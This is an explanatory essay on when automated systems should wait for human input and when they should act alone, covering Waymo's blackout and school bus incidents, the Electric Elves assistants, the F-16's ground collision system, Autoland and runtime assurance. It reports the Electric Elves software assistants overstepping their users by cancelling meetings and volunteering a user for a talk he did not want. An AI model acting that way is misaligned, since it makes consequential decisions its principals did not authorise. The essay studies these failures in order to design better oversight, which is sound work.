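On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But in some cases the software first asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited at the intersection until the agent replied.

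In these cases the cars did not move without a person's agreement. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced this confirmation as an extra precaution when it had few cars on the road. The confirmation had worked in smaller outages. It differs from the usual pattern described to Markey two months later, in which the software answers most of its own questions while it waits.

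Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the day to California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the agents fell behind. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day outside the areas still without power.

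Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for an agent at a dark signal. The company also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it does not say how many of those crossings were made with a confirmation.

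The number of vehicles makes it possible to estimate how such a queue behaves. A blackout keeps producing new requests, unlike the single burst of 1,000, because a car that gets its answer soon reaches another dark signal. If all 829 cars were on the road together, all 70 agents worked only for them, and each request took 20 seconds, the agents could serve each car once every 237 seconds. If the cars drove for four minutes between requests, the agents would just keep up. If they drove for one minute, every request would take about three minutes to answer, for as long as the blackout lasted. A modest increase in how often the cars ask can therefore cause long delays, which may be why Waymo saw little trouble for five hours and then a great deal.

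City officials gave a harsher account. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, writing also for the police, fire and emergency departments, told the commission that driverless cars had directly affected the fire department's response in three events, and that the city's records could not show the full effect. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, officials told a later hearing that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had started the blackout. In its filing, Waymo mentioned two cases in which emergency crews had to move its cars by hand. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference on 9 January, the company's representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars got in the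 way of emergency vehicles, and declined to say how many cars had stalled. Waymo released the figures three weeks later.

The surge also overwhelmed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, which could have limited the damage. Waymo told the hearing that it had answered calls to the hotline late. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the mayor, Daniel Lurie, recalls phoning Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Until then, officials had struggled to reach the company, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*.

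Accounts of the cause also differ. CBS News reported that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, while Waymo blames the backlog. Smith, writing soon after the event, considered both explanations and a third, that the agents answered but the cars rejected every suggestion. Nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on, so slow answers seem a better explanation than a dead connection, though some cars may have lost contact for a while.

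Waymo has since made two changes. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can react sooner than they did in December. The surge came from hundreds of cars sending essentially the same request, so a single decision about the region can replace many separate answers. But a mistake in that decision would affect every car in the region, whereas an agent's mistake affects only one.

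### The Austin school bus

Three weeks after the blackout, a remote agent in another case answered with plenty of time left but gave the wrong answer, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An oncoming Waymo car with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and another vehicle followed it. Nobody was hurt.

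The car had stopped in the right place and could have waited until the bus left, so a faster connection would have made no difference. Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The agent's location makes both less likely, since Waymo's agents abroad are the ones with foreign licences and slower connections. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

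The incident also exposes a weakness in the safeguard that lets the vehicle reject advice. Every company told Markey that its software would not follow unsafe advice, but his office cites Austin as evidence against this. The software can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. Rejecting a wrong answer to a factual question is much harder, because the software refers a question to a human when its own data leave the answer in doubt.

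It can still give its own data some weight. Suppose that the software is 90% sure that the bus has active signals, and that agents give the wrong answer to such questions 2% of the time. If the agent says no, the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

These figures are invented, but they show that even a very reliable agent's "no" can leave a 16% chance that children are crossing. Driving on at those odds would be reckless when waiting would take only a minute. If a second agent independently gave the same answer, the chance would drop to about 0.4%. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake. The second opinion would also add to the agents' workload.

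Waymo's software had also passed school buses when no agent had given it a wrong answer. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, records that the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because a car that had stopped for a school bus might set off again while the bus's signals were still on. According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could treat the stationary car as an obstruction to the bus and drive on to clear the way.

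Waymo had installed a fix by 17 November, but the violations continued. By 1 December the Austin school district had counted 20 since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away while pupils were getting on and off buses, but the company refused.

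In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether Waymo's fix had worked. Most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is still investigating the causes, so nobody outside Waymo yet knows how many of these incidents involved a remote agent. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

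Citations are an imperfect measure. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras. He estimates that Waymo's cars commit such violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. The comparison is uncertain, and five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus were not Waymo's. But the other drivers' behaviour is a poor excuse for a system that had stopped, requested help and then moved on bad advice.

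### More people or fewer questions

Waymo defends remote assistance as a useful extra safeguard for cars that drive themselves. It tells Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison and, even if correct, it covers all the cars' driving, so two failures of remote assistance without a serious crash would hardly change it. It is also an average over many ordinary days, which makes it weak evidence about an event that affects hundreds of cars at once.

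Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail, he called it a "shot across the bow" and said regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the US road safety regulator, argued in the same report that remote staff exist to help when the automated system does not respond as it should. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. Koopman and Cummings would both impose extra permit conditions on fleets above a certain size.

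Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues instead that less human interference would make the cars safer. In the CBS News report, he says the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but regulators had required one. He adds that people in the Bay Area do not trust robots to take control in an emergency.

The blackout gives Riggs some support. The cars already had a rule for dark signals, and many stood still only because a person had not yet confirmed it. Waymo's remedy was to make the cars request confirmation less often. His argument is weaker in Austin. The agent's answer was harmful there, but the software had been passing buses without such answers for months, so removing the agent would not have solved the problem. Fewer requests make the cars safer only where the software would have acted correctly anyway.

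Under the earlier assumptions, a company would need enough backup staff to bring its workforce to nearly five times its normal size to answer 1,000 simultaneous requests within a minute. Most of that workforce would have nothing to do on an ordinary day and would lose practice, the same problems the shared pool was meant to avoid. An earthquake could also bring down the mobile network, leaving agents unable to reach the cars however many were on call. Backup staff are most useful when the network still works and a disturbance raises questions the software can't settle, such as how to respond to an improvised road closure or a police officer's hand signals.

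The two remedies can work together, since every unnecessary confirmation that a company eliminates frees an agent for a harder question. A regulator judging how much backup a fleet needs would have to know how many requests arrive in its busiest ten minutes and how long the slowest answers take, neither of which can be determined from average latency. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is drafting legislation to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

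## The case for letting the machine act when time runs out

Robotaxi companies leave collision avoidance to the software because a remote agent would answer too late. That arrangement conflicts with an aviation principle called human-centred automation, which holds that a human must always keep final authority over the machine. The principle permits level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which requires the operator's consent, but forbids level 6, which leaves the operator only a veto.

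Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has argued since the 1990s that the principle of leaving final authority with people is reasonable but not always right. He concedes the main point in its favour, which is that computers fail, through faulty hardware, software errors or bad data, so operators have to watch any computer that may take over as well as do their own work. But he thinks designers can't decide who should have authority from general arguments. He wants them to use models and experiments to work out how much harm would come, in each situation, from leaving the decision to the person and from taking it away. He calls the result situation-adaptive autonomy, because authority passes back and forth as the situation changes.

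One example in Inagaki's *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005) is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots had extended the speed brakes, panels that increase drag, to descend faster. They then lost track of their position and flew into a mountainous area. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied maximum thrust at once, but the speed brakes stayed out, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that retracting them automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust together. The automation would have helped carry out the pilot's own decision to climb.

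He concludes from this that a machine may take a life-saving action without an order if the operator approved such actions beforehand. The operator still consents, but on the ground, with time to think. The argument is stronger when operators have less time and less expertise. An airliner's ground-proximity system gives trained pilots its most urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. A car's collision warning may give a driver with no special training only a few seconds.

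*Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) reports a computer simulation in which a car follows another under adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance, and the car in front brakes harder than the system can normally match. In one design, the system only tells the driver to brake. In another, it brakes by itself if the driver doesn't respond within a set time, and in a third, it brakes as it sounds the alert. The warning-only design led to significantly more accidents than either of the others, because the simulated drivers had come to rely on the system in calm traffic and needed time to understand the situation. The result depends on how well the model represents real drivers.

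### An engine warning near the decision speed

Inagaki argues mainly from a probability model of the decision whether to stop a take-off after an engine alert. To stop, the pilot must take the first action to slow the aircraft by the time it reaches V1, the speed beyond which the take-off should continue.

In the model, the sensor sometimes gives a false alert. The pilot may judge the alert to be true or false, and may be wrong either way, because a blown tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure. The pilot may also hesitate, unable to decide. Inagaki considers two policies for a pilot who hesitates. The pilot treats the engine as failed under a trustful policy and as working under a distrustful one.

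A wrong or late decision can have three kinds of cost. If the aircraft takes off when it should have stopped, the crew has to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. If it stops for a false alert, the crew has abandoned a take-off for nothing. If the pilot starts to stop above V1, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. Inagaki compares the expected loss, given that an alert has sounded, for an automated system and for a pilot following each policy. The answer depends on the aircraft's speed at the time of the alert:

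| When the alert sounds | Order of expected losses | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot ≤ automation | The pilot |
| Near V1, but a pilot who doesn't hesitate can still stop in time | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot; automation has no fixed place | Depends on the situation |
| So near V1 that only the automation can start stopping in time | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot; automation has no fixed place | Depends on the situation |
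| So near V1 that neither can | Automation ≤ distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot | The automation |

Some invented figures show why the order reverses. Suppose that 20% of alerts are false and that, far below V1, the automation stops for every alert. If a needless stop costs 1, its expected loss is 0.2. A pilot who recognises four in five false alerts, but mistakenly continues after 1% of true ones at a cost of 5, has an expected loss of

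0.2 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.08.

The pilot does better, despite making more kinds of mistake. But if the alert sounds too late for anyone to stop the aircraft, it should take off whether or not the engine has failed. The automation continues the takeoff, so it adds no avoidable loss. If the pilot tries to stop in just 2% of cases, and an overrun counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 2. The pilot may still know more about the engine than the automation does, but that knowledge can no longer change the right answer and can only lead to a mistake.

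A policy of distrusting the alert does at least as well as one of trusting it at every speed. A pilot who can't decide whether to believe the alert should therefore continue the takeoff, presumably because hesitation uses up runway and an overrun is worse than an emergency landing.

A different cockpit display could leave the pilot in charge throughout. Current displays say "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes confuse the two. If the display said "Go" or "Abort" instead, the pilot and the automation would have the same expected loss in the model, even in the last phase. Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. The new messages helped people decide correctly, but some with full authority still overran the runway. There were no overruns when the computer could take over and continue the take-off. Inagaki's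 summary gives neither the number of participants nor the number of overruns, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The result is still evidence that a better display does not remove the delay between reading an instruction and obeying it.

### Whether people accept it

An automatic function can't protect people if its users switch it off, so Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) had people rate their trust in automation that could make decisions when time was short (*Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*). Trust was higher when the automation was more reliable. It fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when the person disagreed with it, even if it was correct.

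Itoh and colleagues looked separately at safety actions that the person could not stop. Trust did not decline if the automation was completely reliable, but tended to decline if it was highly reliable and occasionally wrong. Designers should expect the second result, since no real system is perfect. In an emergency, the machine will also often take over when the person sees the situation differently, and so lose trust even when it is right. Itoh and colleagues conclude that people will accept such automation more readily if they understand the situation. However, these results are ratings of trust, and someone who trusts a system a little less may still leave it on.

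Inagaki, Itoh and Moray had already proposed a partial remedy in 1997, a level of automation between 6 and 7. At level 6.5, the computer announces what it is going to do and does it immediately. The person has no veto, so the announcement doesn't delay the action, but it makes the action less surprising. The cruise control that brakes and sounds its alert at the same time works at this level.

Letting people decide when to use the automation also has drawbacks. In a 1991 laboratory study that Inagaki reviews, people doing several tasks at once managed one of them more efficiently if they chose when to hand another to the computer. But later studies found that this freedom could be less useful when the workload changed abruptly, and that tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on when they were supposed to.

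People who get used to reliable help can also respond more slowly when it fails. Inagaki describes an experiment in which 20 students used a cruise control that could not match hard braking by the car in front. They had to notice the problem themselves in the first three trials, then received a correct alert in each of the next seven. In the eleventh trial the alert failed, and they responded significantly later. The experiment tested a warning, but drivers could come to depend on automatic braking in the same way. A designer who measures response times before fitting automatic braking may therefore underestimate how often it will have to act.

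### Ask, wait, then act

Inagaki's model determines who should decide at a given moment. A machine can also plan to ask a person, wait a while, and then either decide by itself or find a way to get more time. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, call this a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes, and then letting the software agent decide. D means changing the plan to gain time, such as by postponing a meeting.

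They arrived at the idea after an embarrassing experience with Electric Elves, a system of software assistants at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had an assistant, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and offer its user as a speaker. The first version learned from users' choices when to act and when to ask. Once it had asked a user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether that person was coming.

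The team added a five-minute time limit, after which the assistant acted alone. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. Other failures had little to do with the limit. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from past examples, and another postponed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times.

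A fixed time limit failed because the situations differed too much. Users took five minutes on average to answer a question on their office computer, about an hour on a handheld device and two days if the question was whether to give a talk. Acting after five minutes was sensible when the assistant's guess was nearly as good as the user's answer, but it was a poor choice when the user's decision was worth about ten times as much.

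Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a calculation that weighs the quality of each party's decision, the chance of an answer over time, the harm from delay and the harm from extending the deadline. Extending the deadline is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because the extra time is wasted if the person is very unlikely to reply and unnecessary if a reply is about to come. The new assistants treated each postponement as more harmful than the last and could postpone a meeting at most three times. Users could also set their own rules, such as no meetings at lunchtime, or no action without permission in the last five minutes before a meeting.

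About ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and the assistants usually decided on at least half of those delays themselves. These figures show that control passed both ways between users and assistants, but they don't measure how often the decisions were right. The stakes were low, since the worst outcome was an annoyed director. But the same approach applies to a car that brakes gently to buy time while it waits for its driver.

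### How long to wait

The same model yields a rule for when to stop waiting. Let *Q*ₕ be the value of the human's decision and *Q*ₘ the value of the machine's, and let *W*(*t*) be the total cost of delay up to time *t*. The machine asks at time zero and will act at time *T* if it has no answer. If *p*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that none has arrived by *T*, the expected value of the plan is

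*V*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*ₘ − *W*(*T*)].

The integral covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the last term covers those in which the machine has to act. To see whether a slightly longer wait would help, differentiate with respect to *T*. If the two decisions keep their quality over time, the terms containing *W*(*T*) cancel, which leaves

*V*′(*T*) = *p*(*T*) (*Q*ₕ − *Q*ₘ) − *S*(*T*) *W*′(*T*).

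Waiting longer is worthwhile while this is positive. Dividing by *S*(*T*) gives the rule:

*p*(*T*)/*S*(*T*) × (*Q*ₕ − *Q*ₘ) > *W*′(*T*).

The fraction on the left is the chance per second that the human answers, given that they haven't answered yet. The machine should keep waiting as long as that chance, multiplied by the gain in decision quality, exceeds the harm from waiting one more second.

Suppose that the chance of an answer is 0.2 per second, that the human's decision is worth 10 more than the machine's, and that the cost of a further second is 0.5*t*, so that it grows as time passes. The left side is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The machine should wait while 2 > 0.5*t*, which means for 4 seconds. The share of requests answered by then is

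1 − e^(−0.2 × 4) ≈ 55%.

On average, this plan is worth about 3.1 more than acting immediately. The answers add 5.5, and the delay subtracts 2.4. Waiting for as long as the answer takes would be worth 2.5 less than acting immediately, even though the person always replies in the end. Asking is therefore a good idea here only if the machine limits how long it waits.

How the loss from delay grows over time matters as much as how large it is. If every second of delay adds the same loss and the chance of an answer never changes, the choice between acting and waiting is the same at every moment, so the machine should either act at once or wait indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues point out that waiting indefinitely can be best even when the total loss might become high.

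The chance of an answer is rarely constant. If there is initially a one-in-five chance that the driver is asleep and will never answer, each silent second makes that more likely. With the other figures unchanged, the best wait shrinks from 4 seconds to about 2.8. People also need a moment to react, so the chance of an answer in the first instant is close to zero. A machine that based its decision only on that instant might stop waiting before anyone could reply, so it has to compare waits of different lengths.

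In many emergencies, waiting does almost no harm until the last moment at which the machine can still prevent the accident. In those cases, the machine should leave the person in control until just before that moment and then act.

### Pulling up a fighter jet

The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 works this way. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or become so disoriented or preoccupied that they fly a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots.

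While the pilot flies, the computer repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery now, rolling upright and pulling up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. The computer leaves the controls alone until the predicted path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground. It then flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

A simplified calculation shows how late that can be. Take a jet that dives at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second, 1,000 metres above flat ground. It loses 100 metres of height every second and will hit the ground in 10 seconds. If it can pull up with an acceleration *a* of 40 m/s², it follows a curve of radius *v*²/*a*, or 1,000 metres, and loses

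1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 134 metres

before it is level. Allow another 100 metres for one second of rolling upright, and 50 metres as a margin. The recovery must then begin 284 metres above the ground, about 7.2 seconds after the start. Until then the computer can leave the pilot alone without giving up any safety.

Stepping in after five seconds would also prevent the crash, but it would interrupt a pilot who was diving on purpose and meant to pull out after six. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply as part of their work, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interfering. Waiting 7.2 seconds also answers much of the concern about authority, because by then any pilot who wants to survive has to pull up immediately, whatever the original plan. This is the same situation as an engine alert just before V1.

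The computer can still be wrong about the terrain or the aircraft's position, so the pilot can veto the recovery. If the pilot does not respond, for example because they are unconscious, the computer carries out the recovery, which is much more likely to be the right action.

### Landing without a pilot

An incapacitated pilot in a light aircraft needs help for much longer than the few seconds a pull-up takes, because someone has to land the aircraft. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, obtained the first certification for its Autoland system in May 2020. More than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now have it, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). Any passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start by itself.

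An ordinary autopilot follows a course and height the pilot has entered. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* explains that Autoland takes full control, chooses an airport, flies there, lands and tells the passengers how to get out. It also makes the radio calls a pilot would make.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025 in Colorado. A Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, according to Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*. Without oxygen, pilots at that height can become unable to fly within minutes. The pilots put on their masks, and Autoland activated automatically.

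The system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, based on distance and runway length. It radioed the control tower that it would make an automatic emergency landing in 19 minutes and named the runway, according to *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, a report by the Bulgarian public broadcaster BNT. The aircraft landed safely at 2:20 pm, and both pilots walked down the steps.

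Early reports suggested that the pilots had been unable to fly. The FAA said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), and the system's messages described the crew as incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, then said that both pilots had been conscious and had deliberately let the system continue, which it called a "conservative judgment", according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. They left it engaged and watched it because the flying conditions were complex, according to FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*.

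The landing shows that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, with real controllers and other traffic. The pilots could probably have landed it themselves, so the landing does not show that Autoland saved anyone. One weakness was that the system misreported the crew's condition to controllers. An automated system can detect that a pilot is not responding without being able to determine the reason. The error was harmless here because controllers clear the way for an aircraft in distress whatever the crew's condition.

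Daleo reports that, as of October 2026, this was still the only recorded real activation. Even a system that failed half the time could easily succeed in a single attempt, so confidence in Autoland has to rest mainly on its certification tests. But it can be worth having without matching a good pilot, because if the only pilot has collapsed, the alternative is usually a passenger who has never flown a plane.

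### People who know better

The main objection to all these systems is that they take authority from people who may have information the machine lacks. If a system had acted when Petrov did not confirm an attack, it would have taken no account of his reasons for doubting the alarm. Pilots may also know that a sensor has been unreliable all week, or that snow has closed the airport the computer selected.

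Defenders reply that the person can override the machine. The operator of the King Air said its pilots were ready to resume manual control if Autoland malfunctioned. A Royal Australian Air Force training note on the landing lists fallback options and clear authority among its lessons. An override protects people who know better than the machine and are able to act in time, and the machine still acts for those who are unconscious or have too little time.

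The reply is convincing for Autoland, where the crew had 19 minutes to change their minds, but weaker for the fighter jet. In the example above, the 50-metre safety margin amounts to half a second, which is too short for a pilot to notice the recovery, judge it mistaken and cancel it, unless the pilot was already expecting it. An override also works only if people know how to use it under stress. In 1994, an Airbus crashed at Nagoya after its pilot, trying to land, struggled against an automatic climb that he had started by accident and not properly cancelled.

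A second safeguard is to limit what the machine may do. The F-16's system performs one kind of manoeuvre, and only when a crash is imminent. In Inagaki's model, the computer has sole authority over the take-off only when the aircraft can no longer stop. An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock only when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm. With so few situations to consider, designers can ask in advance whether anything a person might know would change the right action. Near V1, almost nothing would change it, and in the last instant before a pull-up, only knowledge of a fault in the computer's data would.

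Many situations fail that test. For the Waymo car in Austin, the right action depended entirely on the answer to its question, and no deadline forced it to act while uncertain. A narrow system would help the driver in the 2.5-second example only if braking is right whatever the object is. Braking usually is right, but a lorry may be following too closely to stop, and a driver who has just looked in the mirror may be the only one who knows this.

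## The case for falling back to a safe state, or not operating at all

Some engineers hold that an automated system should never need a timely answer from an operator, because it should always be able to reach a state in which waiting does no harm. A lift with a faulty door sensor stays at its floor until a mechanic comes. A driver with an unidentified object ahead and a lorry close behind has to choose quickly only because the car is moving. For a car, the usual candidate for such a state is a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside, where the operator can take a minute or an hour to reply.

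Falling back works only if a safe state exists and the system starts moving to it early enough to reach it. Engineers have studied this timing problem under the name "runtime assurance".

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In runtime assurance, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine, and a simple, verified one takes over before recovery becomes impossible. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, a backup controller continuously computes a safe response to the machine's current state, while a monitor checks for an imminent breach of a safety limit. A switch selects which controller's command reaches the machine. In the F-16's ground-collision system, the backup response is to roll and pull up.

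The switch depends on a set of states, *S*, from which the backup can still recover. At each step, the monitor takes the command that the complex controller has proposed and predicts the state it would lead to. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula, which amounts to this:

command sent = the complex controller's command, if the predicted next state is in *S*; otherwise the backup's command.

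The complex controller can then be as sophisticated and unpredictable as its designers like, because it can't take the machine out of *S*. Rueß and Burton point out that engineers can build the monitor and the switch with traditional safety methods, which removes the AI from the safety-critical path. Some designers have the computer work out a safe path while the machine is running and keep the latest one ready, instead of verifying the backup in advance.

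### Why the switch has to come early

A backup for the car in the first example might only brake, at 6 m/s². It can stop the car in time if the object is at least *v*²/12 metres away, which is 75 metres at the car's speed of 30 metres per second. *S* therefore contains every combination of speed and distance in which the distance is at least *v*²/12.

Suppose that the monitor checks the car's state ten times a second and switches only when the car has left *S*. At one check the car is exactly 75 metres from the object, so the monitor does nothing. At the next it is 72 metres away. The backup brakes as hard as it can, and the car hits the object at

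√(30² − 12 × 72) = 6 m/s,

or about 22 km/h, although every component worked as designed.

The monitor therefore has to predict at least one step ahead and allow for the worst the complex controller could do in that step. If that controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, the backup must take over about 89 metres from the object. The car travels 3 metres before the next check and 9 metres before the brakes act, then needs 76.5 metres to stop because it has sped up slightly.

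The road surface matters even more. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², braking alone takes 112.5 metres. A monitor that assumes a dry road will switch to the backup too late in the rain, while one that always assumes a wet road will keep interrupting a safe car when the road is dry. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) identifies this as the main limit on the approach, since the switching rule can be no better than the designers' knowledge of where the backup can recover. Designers often replace the true set of recoverable states with a simple shape that fits inside it, such as an ellipsoid. The computer can check this shape quickly, but the shape leaves out many recoverable states.

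The calculation also relies on the measured distance. If the sensors miss the object, the monitor sees an empty road and does not switch.

### Reactors and the grace period

Nuclear plants have used a fixed version of this rule for decades. When a measurement such as pressure or reactor power crosses a set limit, the protection system inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds, without waiting for an operator. Safety analysts must also show that the plant would stay safe if operators did nothing for a set period afterwards. This period is usually 30 minutes in Germany, Britain and several other European countries. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without operators or mains power.

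*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) describes an incident that shows why reactor designers don't rely on quick handovers. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, the transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual control was not properly completed. Reactor power rose too high within about 40 seconds, whereas a 30-minute grace period is 45 times as long.

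Operators can still act during the grace period, and they may act wrongly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically. But the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the flow within minutes, and part of the core melted.

A reactor that has shut down also stays safe only while it is cooled. The fuel initially gives off 6 or 7% of its full-power heat, about 200 megawatts for a 3,000-megawatt core, and it needs cooling for a long time afterwards. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling. The shutdown gave the operators some time, but they could not restore cooling soon enough, and three cores melted. Mascherona and colleagues note that passive safety measures, which rely on basic physics such as gravity, cannot deal with every accident,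 so plants also need equipment that depends on electricity or people.

### Ten seconds on the motorway

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out a similar sequence for cars with a driver on board. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed without supervision. The driver must respond if the car requests a takeover. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop.

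| Situation | What the system does |
|---|---|
| It needs the driver | Issues a takeover request and keeps driving |
| No answer after 4 seconds at most | Escalates the request and adds a warning the driver can feel |
| No answer after 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre, aiming to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s² |
| Severe failure of the system or the car | May start the manoeuvre at once |
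| Imminent collision | Brakes as hard as necessary, or swerves |

After the manoeuvre, the system switches off, and the car doesn't move again until a person drives it. These figures come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises that version's four later supplements and mentions no change to the figures.

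The ten seconds are a minimum, which keeps the car from stopping before anyone could reasonably have answered. At the maximum permitted speed of 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in that time and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s². If the point where the system must stop operating is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before that point. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before it.

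A sleeping driver can delay the stop much longer. The system must look for signs such as blinking and head movements, and treat the driver as unavailable if it hasn't detected at least two kinds in the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before issuing the takeover request. About 55 seconds can therefore pass between the driver's last blink and the start of the manoeuvre, enough for the car to travel nearly two kilometres.

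The wait is tolerable because the car can still drive itself. The regulation requires the system to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without the driver's help, at any speed at which it operates, so the driver never has to identify an object within the 2.5 seconds available. A collision counts as imminent once preventing it requires braking at 5 m/s² or more. The car travelling at 30 m/s reaches that point 90 metres from the object, two seconds after detecting it. Emergency braking at 6 m/s² must then begin within half a second to avoid a collision.

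The design is weakest when a fault affects the driving itself. The regulation then lets the car start its manoeuvre at once, but also allows for the system no longer meeting the requirements after a severe failure.

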